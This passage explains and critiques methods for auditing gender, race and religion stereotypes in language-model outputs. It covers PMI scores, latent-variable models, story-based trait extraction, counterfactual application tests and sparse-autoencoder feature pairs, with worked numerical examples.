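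If the interpretation is right, a feature is better understood as a theme that combines with others than as an isolated concept. Girrbach and Akata also merge the features into any number of topics without retraining the network. An auditor could then compare groups on a few dozen broad topics and turn to the thousands of original features wherever the groups differ.

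## Both methods applied to language models: words generated for politicians' names

A latent-variable model takes more work than a table of PMI scores, so an auditor needs to know what the extra work adds. Karolina Stańczak and colleagues ran both methods on the same language-model output in *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models*, released in 2021 and published in revised form in the journal PLOS ONE in 2023. The models they studied are from the generation of BERT, which fills in missing words and does not hold conversations. The largest had 570 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The findings are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison of methods is still useful.

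### From names to adjectives

The researchers took the names and listed genders of about 250,000 politicians born before 2001 from Wikidata. The English list has 206,493 men, 44,703 women and 66 people in a third category. It leaves out two entries for animals that had run for election.

BERT-type models learn by predicting hidden words in existing text. The researchers gave each model a politician's name next to a blank and recorded the most probable words for the blank. The blank came before the name in English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian, and after it in Arabic, French and Spanish, to match the usual position of adjectives. The researchers avoided full sentences because the wording can affect which words the model predicts. For example, Spanish has two verbs for "to be", and "Obama está bueno" implies that Obama is good-looking, not that he is a good person.

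The researchers kept only the adjectives and verbs from each list and reduced them to their dictionary forms. For each name, they used the 20 most probable adjectives in English and the top 100 in the other languages, along with 20 verbs in every language.

A bare blank holds only one token, the unit in which a model reads text, so a word that the model splits into several tokens can never appear. The model also has no indication that the blank should contain a description. "Bella", "misty" and "stormy" were all associated with women, but they are also women's first names, and one French list of words for men includes "baptiste". The models may have been completing names here.

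The journal version refers to six language models, but its table lists 11 versions of five English models and five versions of three multilingual ones. An appendix to the 2021 preprint has six multilingual versions because it lists BERT with and without capital letters separately.

The researchers used the merged English sentiment lexicon from Hoyle and colleagues for the latent-variable model. They built lexicons for the other six languages in the same way, and tested them by classifying texts by the average rating of their words. The French lexicon scored 72.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, while a model trained on labelled texts scored 97.4. The Spanish lexicon scored only 54.8, but the trained model scored 50.7. The researchers treat these scores as a lower bound on how well the lexicons rate single words, which is doubtful because averaging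 over a whole text can cancel out errors in individual ratings.

### Two methods, similar words

PMI needed only the generated words and the politicians' genders. The latent-variable model also needed the lexicon and settings for its two penalties, and the researchers averaged its results over 40 combinations of settings. Unlike PMI, it produced separate lists of negative, neutral and positive words for each gender.

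The table shows some of the English adjectives. The ratios are calculated assuming natural logarithms. The last column gives a word's deviation only if it was among the ten highest for that word's gender and sentiment.

| Adjective | PMI with women | PMI with men | Ratio between the genders | Latent-variable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde | 1.7 | −2.2 | 49 times as likely for women | Neutral, 2.9 |
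| Beautiful | 1.5 | −1.4 | 18 times as likely for women | Positive, 3.2 |
| Divorced | 1.5 | −2.4 | 49 times as likely for women | Negative, 3.4; neutral, 2.9 |
| Translucent | 1.4 | −2.1 | 33 times as likely for women | Positive, 3.0 |
| Dreadful | 1.6 | −1.3 | 18 times as likely for women | Not in the top ten |
| Capitalist | −3.4 | 0.2 | 37 times as likely for men | Not in the top ten |

Both methods linked women to appearance and marital status. Of the 15 words with the largest PMI gaps, 13 were adjectives associated with women, and seven of these also appeared in the latent-variable model's top-ten lists for women. For men, the words with the largest PMI gaps were the political labels "capitalist" and "bolshevik". The latent-variable model listed "fascist" among the negative words for men, and "bold" and "independent" among the positive ones.

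This agreement is weak confirmation because the latent-variable model is an extension of PMI and both methods used the same generated words. Any quirk in those words can affect both sets of results. "Translucent" is a likely example, since both methods associate it strongly with women but it does not match any obvious stereotype. The researchers call PMI "less accurate", but they did not test either method on data with known associations. They also do not report how closely the two full rankings match.

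*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) provides better support for the link to appearance, using newer models and a different method. It compared the probabilities that 24 multilingual models gave to male and female versions of the same sentence, such as "I am emotional" followed by "he said" or "she said". The idea that women are beautiful was among the strongest stereotypes in all the models.

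In the study of politicians, the researchers inferred the link to appearance from reading the word lists. They also sorted the 100 adjectives with the largest deviations for each gender into the 13 senses from the earlier study of books, and ran permutation tests. In some models, negative adjectives for men were more often about feelings than those for women, and positive ones were more often about the mind. The researchers report no significant difference for the body sense, which had distinguished positive descriptions of women in the books.

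Only the latent-variable model sorted words by sentiment, but it sorted them imprecisely. For women, "divorced" is on both the negative and neutral lists, and "pregnant" is on both the neutral and positive lists. "Great" is a negative word for men. The researchers attribute some of this to the low deviations of men's words, which let neutral words onto the negative list. It would be much simpler for an auditor to look up PMI's highest-scoring words in the lexicon, but the researchers do not compare the two approaches.

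The researchers also conclude that words associated with men often describe women too, whereas words associated with women seldom describe men. They base this on the deviations, which in English reach 3.4 for women and 1.5 for men. As in the study of books, unequal group sizes could produce much of that difference. Men make up 82% of the English list, so the highest possible PMI is about 0.20 for men and 1.73 for women.

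The PMI gap avoids this problem by comparing the two groups directly. By this measure, some words, such as "capitalist", are almost as specific to men as "blonde" is to women. Still, 13 of the 15 largest gaps are towards women, so group size may not explain all of the asymmetry.

A large gap also does not mean a word is common. In the University of Copenhagen's 2021 press release *Our computers are sexist towards male and female politicians*, one of the researchers said language models "often" describe female politicians as "beautiful" or "hysterical". The PMI gap for "beautiful" would be the same even if the models generated it for 1.8% of women and 0.1% of men.

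### Gender from a database

The researchers took each politician's gender from Wikidata, but the language models were given only a name. A model might recognise the politician, infer a gender from the first name, or do neither. The researchers assume that the names appeared in the models' training data, because every politician has a Wikipedia page in at least one of the seven languages. However, a page in French does not guarantee that the name appeared in the Hindi training data. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) found in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* that newer models often misclassify female members of the European Parliament as male.

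PMI can handle any number of groups, so the researchers also calculated scores for a third category, which the journal version calls non-binary. They restricted the latent-variable model to women and men because the non-binary group was small. That group's highest-scoring English adjectives were "smaller", "militant" and "distinctive", with PMI scores between 5.6 and 5.8, and the researchers found no pattern in these adjectives.

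A word can score this high with very little data. If the models generated a word for 12 of the 251,262 politicians in the English list, and one of the 12 belonged to the third category, the word's PMI with that category would be about 5.8.

The category also combines different groups of people. In every language except English, it contains 55 transgender women, four transgender men and eight people with other labels, such as non-binary or genderfluid, according to an appendix to the revised version. Even with far more data in the same proportions, the scores would mostly reflect transgender women.

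### Sentiment in seven languages

To test whether the models described one gender more favourably, the researchers took the 100 adjectives with the largest deviations for each gender and counted how many were negative, neutral or positive. They then used an analysis of variance to separate the effects of language, model family and model size.

The following estimates for multilingual BERT are sums of the effects that Stańczak and colleagues published. The share of positive French adjectives for women is calculated using −0.035 in place of a printed effect of −0.350, which is assumed to be a misprint because it would make the share negative.

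| Language | Negative, men | Negative, women | Positive, men | Positive, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 33% | 40% | 35% |
| Chinese | 28% | 27% | 46% | 45% |
| English | 40% | 30% | 18% | 25% |
| French | 33% | 39% | 32% | 31% |
| Hindi | 30% | 35% | 32% | 30% |
| Russian | 29% | 30% | 24% | 28% |
| Spanish | 28% | 29% | 48% | 41% |

The adjectives for women were more favourable than those for men in English, but less favourable in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. Russian adjectives for women were more often positive and also slightly more often negative. The researchers found no significant pattern in Chinese. The journal version says at one point that French words were more negative for men, but its own figures indicate the opposite.

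Most of the English-only models also generated more negative words for men. The researchers suspect this comes from a few strongly positive words for women, such as "beloved". In these percentages, as in the study of books, a rare adjective counts as much as a common one.

Comparing women and men within a language is more reliable than comparing languages. Each language had its own lexicon, and a lexicon that rates more words as negative makes the results more negative for both genders. The English results used the 20 most probable adjectives per name, while the others used the top 100, which includes less likely words. The range of available words also differed by language, and multilingual BERT generated only 53 different Chinese adjectives for men and 53 for women. Since the researchers kept up to 100 per name, almost every politician probably received almost all of them, so a gender difference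 could hardly show up.

The researchers also looked separately at the most popular politicians, at politicians from countries where the language is official, and at those born before and after the baby boom, but found no significant patterns. *Gender Representation in Large Language Models* (2026) later supported the broader conclusion that results depend on the language, reporting that gender bias varies across languages, models and types of stereotype.

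### Model size

Contrary to earlier work, the researchers found that larger models did not tend to be significantly more biased than smaller ones. The evidence for this is thin, because they tested whether model size changed the sentiment of the words generated for each gender, but not whether it changed the difference between the genders.

Some of the effects of model size were significant, but the gap between men and women did not grow steadily with size in ALBERT, the only model in the study with four sizes. In the smallest version, the estimated share of negative adjectives was 39% for men and 28% for women, a gap of 11 percentage points. The gap was only 7 points in the second-smallest version and about 20 points in the largest, where the shares were 49% for men and 30% for women.

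Rowe and colleagues later tested a much wider range of model sizes, using Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The larger models had stronger gender stereotypes. The smallest was almost as large as the biggest model in the study of politicians, so the earlier result is weak evidence about models of current size.

### Grammatical gender as a source of false associations

In Spanish, French and several of the other languages, adjectives change form to match the gender of the noun, and many professions have different nouns for women and men. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) points out that some associations between words and gender are therefore expected in such languages. If an auditor counts "amigo" and "amiga", the male and female forms of "friend", as separate words, each will appear strongly gendered even if the models treat women and men alike.

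If the models generated a word for "friend" for 1% of the men and 1% of the women in the Spanish list, they would produce "amigo" 2,265 times and "amiga" 509 times. The PMI gap would be zero if the two forms were counted as one word, but if they were counted separately, "amiga" would have the highest possible PMI for women in that list, about 1.70, because it occurs only with women.

Stańczak and colleagues reduced words to their dictionary forms to prevent this, but some feminine forms remained. The latent-variable model's Spanish lists for women include "amiga" (female friend), "chica" (girl), "fundadora" (female founder) and "protegida" (protected). A similar failure is harder to spot in the lists for men, because the dictionary form of a Spanish adjective is masculine.

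The order of the Spanish words means little either. To one decimal place, all ten neutral adjectives for men have a deviation of 0.6, and all ten for women have 1.8. The ten negative adjectives for women range only from 1.8 to 1.9. Small changes in the data or settings could easily reorder these lists or bring in other words.

Grammatical gender can also affect words that have nothing to do with people. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (2019) reports that grammatical gender appears in word embeddings in much the same way as social bias. McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained embeddings on subtitles to measure how strong the effect can be. They tested whether grammatically masculine nouns were closer to male words, and feminine nouns to female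 words. They chose nouns for everyday objects that have opposite genders in German and Spanish, such as "sun" and "moon", so that meaning could not easily explain the same result in both languages.

The association with grammatical gender was strong in both languages. In German it had an effect size of 1.9, compared with 0.85 for the stereotype that links men with careers and women with family. When McCurdy and Serbetçi reduced every word in the training text to its dictionary form, the test statistic for grammatical gender fell from more than 2.3 to less than 0.2 in both languages.

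In the study of politicians, the models had learned from ordinary text, and the researchers reduced only the generated words to dictionary forms. This merges different forms of a word but cannot undo what a model learned from grammar. A Spanish adjective usually has to be feminine to match a woman's name, and the model may favour adjectives that are common in the feminine because they often describe feminine nouns. For example, "magnético" is on the list of negative adjectives for women, and its feminine form appears in "resonancia magnética", the Spanish term for a magnetic resonance scan. Grammar is a more plausible explanation for this than a stereotype, although the study does not test it.

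The researchers also raise the opposite possibility, that grammatical gender could weaken stereotypes. For instance, "la espada fuerte" (the strong sword) uses a stereotypically male adjective to describe a feminine noun. Both effects could occur, each for different words.

Comparing sentences with the same grammatical pattern is one way to separate grammar from stereotypes. Rowe and colleagues found that models strongly preferred masculine forms in French and Russian, so they measured how much this preference differed between sentences about male and female stereotypes. A general preference for masculine forms affects both sets of sentences and largely cancels out.

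Researchers can also remove grammatical gender from the embeddings. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) treats grammatical gender and gender in meaning as two separate directions and removes the first before measuring bias. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) extends this to models whose embeddings depend on the surrounding text, including two of the multilingual models from the study of politicians. Xiao and Li estimated the grammatical direction as the difference between the average embeddings of masculine and feminine nouns, using about 6,000 inanimate nouns each in Spanish and French.

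With nouns in neutral template sentences, removing this direction reduced the gap between masculine and feminine nouns by 96% to 99%. It preserved 76% to 92% of the gap between pairs of job titles such as "actor" and "actriz". These results suggest that the two kinds of gender can largely be separated in the embeddings, at least in two closely related languages.

This correction does not apply directly to a list of generated words. An auditor could repeat the test with names of objects instead of politicians' names. If "magnético" is as strongly associated with objects that have grammatically feminine names as with women, grammar is the likely cause.

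## Finding associations in open-ended text from chat models

When a model fills a blank with one word, an auditor can count that word directly as a label. Chat models write whole stories and answers, so the auditor must first define the label space by deciding what in a text counts as a label. A label could be a word, a trait such as "nervous", or a fact about a character, such as their occupation.

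The extra work is worthwhile because models that do well on multiple-choice tests can still produce stereotypes in free text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used set of questions about stereotypes. But Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, found harmful stereotypes in stories from all 23 recent models they tested. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models that read both images and text show more bias in stories than in exam-style answers. Auditors often choose short stories because, as *Neutrality Bites* (2026) explains, stories can expose biases that are less visible in constrained tasks, such as reviewing job applications.

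### Counting words

The easiest label space is the vocabulary of the texts. Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, had eight models write short German texts about people whose gender was clear from a name, an occupation or a family relationship. For each word w, they calculated

bias(w) = log [ P(w | f) / P(w | m) ],

where f and m stand for texts about women and men. This is the PMI gap under another name. Words about football were more common in texts about men, and words about fashion and painting in texts about women.

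The researchers kept every word that occurred at least twice, which gives little protection against chance. But to estimate how large the scores would be without any difference in gender, they also randomly split the texts about women into two halves and calculated the score between them, then did the same for men. These scores were closer to zero than the scores between women and men, which suggests that gender did affect the texts. The comparison is conservative, because each half contains only half as many texts, which makes the standard errors about 1.4 times as large. The differences were small, however, and Gnadt and colleagues warn that gendered word endings they failed to remove may explain part of them.

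The names "Greta" and "Muhamed" also led the models to write about famous people, so some words reflected a celebrity rather than a gender. The grammatical gender of nouns in the prompt affected the gender of the characters. German has two common nouns for a person of any gender, the feminine "Person" and the masculine "Mensch". When the prompt used either noun and gave no other hint, the character's gender matched the noun's in 53% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. If the noun had no effect and the prompts used both nouns equally, about half would match.

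### Counting categories of words

An auditor can combine rare words with dictionaries that group words by theme. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories for a daughter or a son. They counted words about agency (acting and achieving), communion (warmth and relationships) and other themes in 62,711 stories. Three people also read 50 matched pairs of stories and judged how strongly each theme came across. The last column shows how well the word counts matched the readers' judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking.

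| Theme | Daughters, per 1,000 words | Sons, per 1,000 words | Change for sons | Correlation with readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% | 0.25 |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% | 0.67 |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% | 0.04 |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% | 0.12 |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% | Too few words |

The percentage changes come from a Poisson regression, a simple generative model of word counts with a separate baseline for each combination of chat model, country and storyteller. Here the regression adds almost nothing to the raw counts. For agency, both give a log ratio of 0.082 between the two rates. They agree because the researchers requested stories about both daughters and sons in every combination, which left little for the regression to correct.

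A more serious concern is that the number of words about ability, which was 13% higher in stories for sons, had almost no relation to how capable the characters seemed to readers. One reason may be that the dictionaries count words about every character, and a story for a daughter may not be about a girl. The largest change, for career, is based on only 320 words in the collection.

### A fixed list of facts

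A language model can read each story and record facts about the main character, which brings the labels closer to what readers notice. Le Jeune and colleagues listed 79 possible values for 19 attributes, such as religion, income and occupation. Each story prompt fixed one value and a situation, such as going to a job interview. Across 10 languages, this produced about 650,000 stories. Three language models then extracted the other attributes from each story and could answer "unknown".

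The researchers measured each association by its lift, which is PMI before taking the logarithm:

Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

They kept associations that had a lift of at least 2, which is a base-2 PMI of at least 1, and that passed a significance test. The test used a stricter variant of Benjamini and Hochberg's method that remains valid when labels overlap. The lift cut-off excludes any value that already describes more than half of the characters, because its lift can never reach 2.

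Each model produced between 20 and 45 associations that a panel of 247 people in the UK rated as harmful. All 23 models linked non-binary characters to the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters to finance.

A fixed list of attributes makes languages and models easy to compare, but it can't reveal that women are more often described as "nervous" if nervousness is not on the list. Associations between pairs of attributes can also have a hidden cause. In English stories, some harmful associations with Christians seemed to arise because the models portrayed them as working-class Latin American immigrants. Counting pairs can't separate such influences, but Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that generative models with latent variables could.

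### Letting a language model create the labels

The Bias Association Discovery Framework of Pan and colleagues does not use a fixed list of traits. The researchers asked models for stories of up to ten sentences about one or two characters in one of 87 places, which fall into ten categories such as healthcare and sports. For each model and each type of two-character prompt, they generated 29,580 stories, with 8,700 for gender and 10,440 each for race and religion.

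The researchers turned the stories into labels in several steps:

1. The language model Qwen3-32B listed each character's defining traits, then checked the list against the story and removed unsupported traits.
2. It split compound traits. For example, a description of someone who chats casually and appears relaxed became "conversational" and "laid-back".
3. The researchers merged phrases whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.63, where 1 is the maximum. "Engages in friendly banter" and "participates in friendly banter" became one label.

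The researchers then selected labels using a distinctiveness score and a chi-squared test, which checks whether a label's frequency differs between identities by more than chance would explain. Finally, they used Qwen3-32B to remove traits that are true of an identity by definition.

The table shows the number of associations found in stories by Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. Each trait is counted separately in each category of place.

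| Prompt | Women | Men | Each racial identity | Each religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One character | 169 | 113 | 333–436 | 777–968 |
| Two characters | 277 | 167 | 590–684 | 678–832 |
| Two characters, good and bad experiences | 423 | 251 | 591–701 | 687–856 |
| Two characters, bad experiences | 524 | 329 | 632–690 | 735–856 |

In stories with one character, women were often "determined". In stories with two, women were more often "nervous" or "anxious" and men "supportive". This suggests the model tended to write about a man reassuring a worried woman, a pattern that could not appear in stories with one character. Prompts for bad experiences produced harsher traits, including "struggles to communicate" for Asian characters and "experiences racial scrutiny" for Black characters. Some associations were less familiar as stereotypes, such as the one between Black characters and entrepreneurship.

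The prompts may have encouraged some of these results. The race stories described characters with phrases such as "Lamar, black race", an unusual wording that could lead a model to write about race. For religion, many of the strongest associations were practices, such as Buddhists meditating. The filter kept these because people of other religions can meditate too. It even kept "collaborates with a Buddhist" as an association for Buddhists. The large counts for religion are therefore not good evidence that the model is more biased about religion than about gender.

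### How reliable are the extracted traits?

Pan and colleagues checked the first three steps by hand on 50 stories. The extraction found 98.6% of the relevant traits, and 93.3% of the traits it listed were correct. Compound traits were split correctly 97.1% of the time. For merging, they reported a homogeneity of 1, meaning no group mixed different traits, and a completeness of 0.89, meaning some equivalent phrases ended up in separate groups.

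These are good results, but 50 stories are a weak test of merging. The number of possible pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of phrases, so there are far more chances for a wrong merge among 29,580 stories. The published lists also contain phrases that should probably have been merged, such as "nervous" and "experienced anxiety", which are separate entries among the ten strongest associations for women in healthcare settings.

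Overall accuracy also can't show whether the extractor makes different errors for different groups. If about 7% of the traits are wrong for women and men alike, the errors mostly add noise. But if the extractor, Qwen3-32B, labels hesitation as nervousness more often when the character is a woman, it creates an association that the audit attributes to the model that wrote the stories. An auditor could test this by swapping the names and pronouns in finished stories and extracting the traits again.

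### What the distinctiveness score measures

For a concept Y and an identity A, the score is

S(Y, A) = [ n_A(Y) − min n_B(Y) ] / N_A.

Here n_A(Y) is the number of characters with identity A who have the trait, min n_B(Y) is the lowest such number among the other identities, and N_A is the total number of characters with identity A. All three counts cover a single category of places. Negative scores become zero.

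With two groups of equal size, the score is the demographic parity gap, so it favours common traits, as the gap did in the photo study. For example, if 90 of 1,000 women and 50 of 1,000 men in healthcare stories are nervous, the score for women is 0.04. The groups have to be the same size because the formula subtracts counts instead of rates. If 10% of 1,000 women and 10% of 500 men were nervous, women would score 0.05 despite the equal rates.

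With more than two groups, the score can be misleading even if the groups are the same size. The next table uses invented counts for 600 characters of each racial identity. The chi-squared test would be significant in both cases.

| | Asian | Black | Middle Eastern | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: nervous characters | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Case 1: score | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: nervous characters | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
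| Case 2: score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

In case 1, nervousness is distinctive of Asian characters. In case 2, only White characters stand out, because they are nervous less often, but the method finds three associations, none of them for White characters. Asian characters score 0.05 in both cases. Pan and colleagues interpret a high score to mean that a trait is much more frequent for one identity than for any other, but this interpretation is wrong in case 2.

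This happens in the published results. With prompts for bad experiences, "feels frustrated" in the workplace is among the ten strongest associations for Asian, Black and White characters. The identity with the lowest count always scores zero, so Middle Eastern characters must have had this trait least often. The same is true of "feels frustrated" in sports. Subtracting the average rate of the other identities would make this clearer. In case 2, the result would be about 0.02 for each of the first three groups and −0.05 for White characters.

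The published average scores aren't useful for judging how large the differences are, because they don't match the formula. The largest categories have 1,200 men and 1,200 women, and a significant difference requires at least four more characters in one group than in the other. Any significant association for men should therefore score at least 4/1,200, or about 0.0033, but the published average for men in stories with one character is 0.0018.

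### No correction for multiple tests

Pan and colleagues accept any association with a p-value below 0.05 and don't describe any correction for the number of tests. They tested each concept in each category of places, so about 5% of the combinations in which identity made no difference would be accepted by chance.

The published p-values give a rough idea of how much the lack of correction for multiple testing matters. If every significant result came from chance, the p-values would be spread fairly evenly between 0 and 0.05, with an average of about 0.025. In stories with one character, the average is 0.024 for men's associations and 0.020 for women's, so chance could account for many of them. For the four religions it is about 0.01, which suggests that many of those associations are real. The lack of correction also weakens comparisons between prompts, because a prompt that leads to more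 varied stories produces more concepts to test and so more false positives.

The chi-squared test also treats characters as independent, but each two-character story contributes one man and one woman to the gender comparison. If one tends to be calm when the other is anxious, the test overstates the evidence. A test for matched pairs would avoid this.

### Testing what changes a decision

The story studies fix a few identities and search many possible outputs. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) instead take a single yes-or-no decision as the output and search for features of the input that change it. They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

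For each set of applications, OpenAI's model o3 read 30 examples and proposed features that might affect the decision, such as gender or formal writing. It did not see any decisions by the model under test. Another language model then rewrote each application in two versions, one that emphasised the feature and one that removed or reversed it. A third model checked whether the rewriting had changed anything else, and this check eliminated 42% of the proposed features.

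The effect of a feature is the difference in acceptance rates between the two versions. The researchers tested it with McNemar's test, which uses only the applications for which the decision changed. If D⁺ applications succeed only with the feature and D⁻ only without it, the test statistic is

(D⁺ − D⁻)² / (D⁺ + D⁻).

For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans at a rate 3.7 percentage points higher when an application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one. Over 2,500 applications, that is a net difference of about 93 decisions, with a p-value of about one in a million.

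The table shows some of the other effects.

| Decision | Model | Change to the application | Effect on acceptance, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | Claude Sonnet 4 | Male instead of female | −5.1 |
| Job interview | QwQ-32B | Spanish language skills | +4.0 |
| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | +6.0 |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | +4.4 |
| University place | QwQ-32B | Female instead of male | +6.0 |
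| University place | Gemma 3 12B | White-sounding name | −5.8 |

All the reported gender effects favoured women, and all the reported effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. An auditor working from a list of historical stereotypes might have expected the opposite.

Unlike Pan and colleagues, Arcuschin and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction to all the features they tested in each run. They tested seven models on three decisions, giving 21 runs, each with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. False alarms would therefore be expected in about one run at most, but they reported 52 effects. A third of their confidence intervals include zero, probably because they calculated the intervals with a method for two independent groups, which ignores that both versions come from the same application. This likely makes the intervals too wide, so they do not contradict the test.

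The results leave out some features that affected the decisions, because the researchers were looking for hidden biases. They dropped a feature if the model gave it as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Models that openly discuss race or gender therefore have fewer entries. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. An auditor interested in unequal decisions, whether or not the model explains them, should leave this filter out.

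To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted 40 biases by instructing a model to favour or penalise certain features without saying so. The method detected 34 of them and got the direction right each time. It missed the other six because the filter wrongly classified them as biases the model had mentioned.

### How an effect differs from a co-occurrence

Arcuschin and colleagues change a detail about the applicant in a loan application and compare the model's decisions on the two versions. The income and credit score are the same in both, so they can't explain why the decisions differ. By contrast, counting how often an image tagger gives "man" and "bicycle" to the same photograph doesn't show whether it would still give the "bicycle" tag if the rider were a woman.

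Story studies fall between the two. When researchers choose the identity in the prompt, differences between large sets of stories are effects of that wording, even though researchers measure them by counting. But the stories also differ in other ways, so researchers need many of them to detect an effect and have to decide which differences to count.

Even a controlled change may affect more than intended. Adding fluent Spanish to a CV suggests an ethnic background but also adds a skill that an employer may reasonably value. A follow-up test suggested the effect of adding Spanish went beyond a general preference for multilingual people. The search is also limited to features that the proposing model generates. The researchers ran the loan test five times on one model and found a gender effect every time but an English proficiency effect only four times.

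Arcuschin and colleagues used at most about 2% of the applications to generate ideas and tested each idea on hundreds or thousands of applications. Pan and colleagues found and tested their associations in the same stories. They could have run far fewer tests by finding candidate traits in some stories and testing only those traits in new stories. Arcuschin and colleagues note that their approach could extend to open-ended text if the yes-or-no decision were replaced with another measurement, such as how often a trait appears.

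## Tests against associations that are already known

Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases themselves, so they knew how many of those biases their search had missed. Most audits have no such check, so nobody knows what they failed to find. Readers can't judge a method's accuracy by whether its results look right, because that depends on which stereotypes they already know. A link between women and "beautiful" looks right to them, and a link between women and "translucent" looks wrong, because only the first is a familiar stereotype.

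The closest researchers can come to validating the method is to test it on associations they already know. They can plant an association in a collection of texts and check whether the method finds it. They can also compare the method's scores with an independent measurement, as Valentini and colleagues did with the share of women in each occupation.

### A label space of 61,521 features

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, planted associations in a label space about three times as large as the one Aka and colleagues used. Their labels are features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Each feature tends to match a single concept, such as mentions of dogs. A language model then compares ten phrases in which a feature is active with ten in which it is not,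 and briefly describes the difference.

Jiang and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with 65,536 features, which the company Goodfire had trained on the activations of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Llama only processes the texts, so they can come from people or from any other model. For each text, the researchers record whether each feature is active anywhere in it, which produces the same kind of yes-or-no table that Aka and colleagues made from photo tags.

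Descriptions were available for 61,521 features, which form about 1.9 billion pairs. The researchers suggest that the other 4,015 may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features. If so, an auditor looking for links between insults and social groups lacks some of the most relevant labels.

To reduce 1.9 billion pairs to a readable list, the researchers keep those with a high nPMI and dissimilar descriptions, so that "dog" and "pet" do not count as a discovery. They measure similarity with text embeddings. They also drop features that describe syntax. When they analyse real data, they also drop pairs that are mostly active on the same or neighbouring tokens.

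The similarity filter can remove stereotypes that a bias audit should detect, and it is more likely to remove familiar ones than unfamiliar ones. Embeddings themselves contain stereotypes, so the descriptions of a feature for nurses and a feature for women may be similar enough for the filter to drop the pair.

Rare features are another risk, since nPMI gives its maximum score to two features that each occur once, in the same text. If 5,000 features each occurred in just one of 1,000 texts, about 12,500 pairs would reach that maximum by chance. An auditor therefore also needs a minimum count.

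### Croatian emojis and baseball slang

For the test, a language model wrote texts that made unusual combinations of Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules with slang, and conservative opinions about economics with an academic tone. The economics texts contain two associations because they pair economics with both an academic tone and conservative views. Jiang and colleagues planted 10 of these texts among 990 from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. The pairs of features that passed the filter included ones that matched the planted associations. The method also worked when 10 to 100 of 10,000 texts were planted.

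For comparison, the researchers gave the texts to a language model and asked it for up to ten correlations between different features. With 1,000 texts, the model's success depended on the order of the texts. The collection of 10,000 was too long for the model to read at once, so the researchers split it into ten batches. The table shows the number of batches in which the model named each association.

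| Planted association | 20 planted texts | 50 planted texts | 100 planted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The language model was clearly unreliable in any one batch, but its task differed from that of the feature counts, which covered the whole collection. With 20 planted texts, a batch contained only two on average. The language model could also give only ten answers per batch, and on ordinary Pile texts it used many of them for true but unsurprising correlations, such as the one between medical research and specialised medical terms. With 50 or 100 planted texts, it named each of the four associations in at least one batch, so an auditor who read all of its answers, at most 100, would have seen them all.

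The researchers also used keywords based on the known answer to judge whether the autoencoder had succeeded. For the Croatian texts, a pair counted as a match if one description contained "Croatian", "Russian" or "Slavic" and the other contained "emoji" or "emoticon". An auditor who doesn't know the answer would have to recognise the pair in a list of candidates.

The planted associations were also much stronger than most stereotypes. In the larger collection, Jiang and colleagues kept only pairs with an nPMI above 0.8. Suppose 50 planted texts all contain both features, and the first feature occurs nowhere else. The pair then passes the cut-off only if the second feature occurs in at most 94 of the remaining 9,950 texts. In the earlier invented example, label B was three times as common with women as with men, but its nPMI with "woman" was only 0.26. The test therefore shows that the method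 can find rare, nearly exclusive combinations, but not whether it can find moderate differences between large groups.

### Results on real texts

Jiang and colleagues next searched 5,000 Pile texts and 5,000 online comments from the CivilComments dataset. Nobody knew the true associations in these, so a language model checked a sample of texts for each concept, and the researchers recalculated nPMI from its answers. Pairs from the autoencoder generally scored higher than pairs a language model had suggested. One suggested pair linked criticism of "fake news" to Russian interference in elections, but the two never occurred together in the sample.

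A correlated topic model did worse, and most of its pairs had low scores. This type of model is related to LDA, but the presence of one topic can make another more or less likely. The researchers fitted 100 topics and counted a topic as present in a text if it was among the top five for that text.

These baselines were not fairly matched. The autoencoder pairs had already passed an nPMI cut-off of 0.6, while the researchers describe no such selection for the topic pairs or the language model's suggestions. A method that keeps only pairs with high nPMI will do well when nPMI is calculated again.

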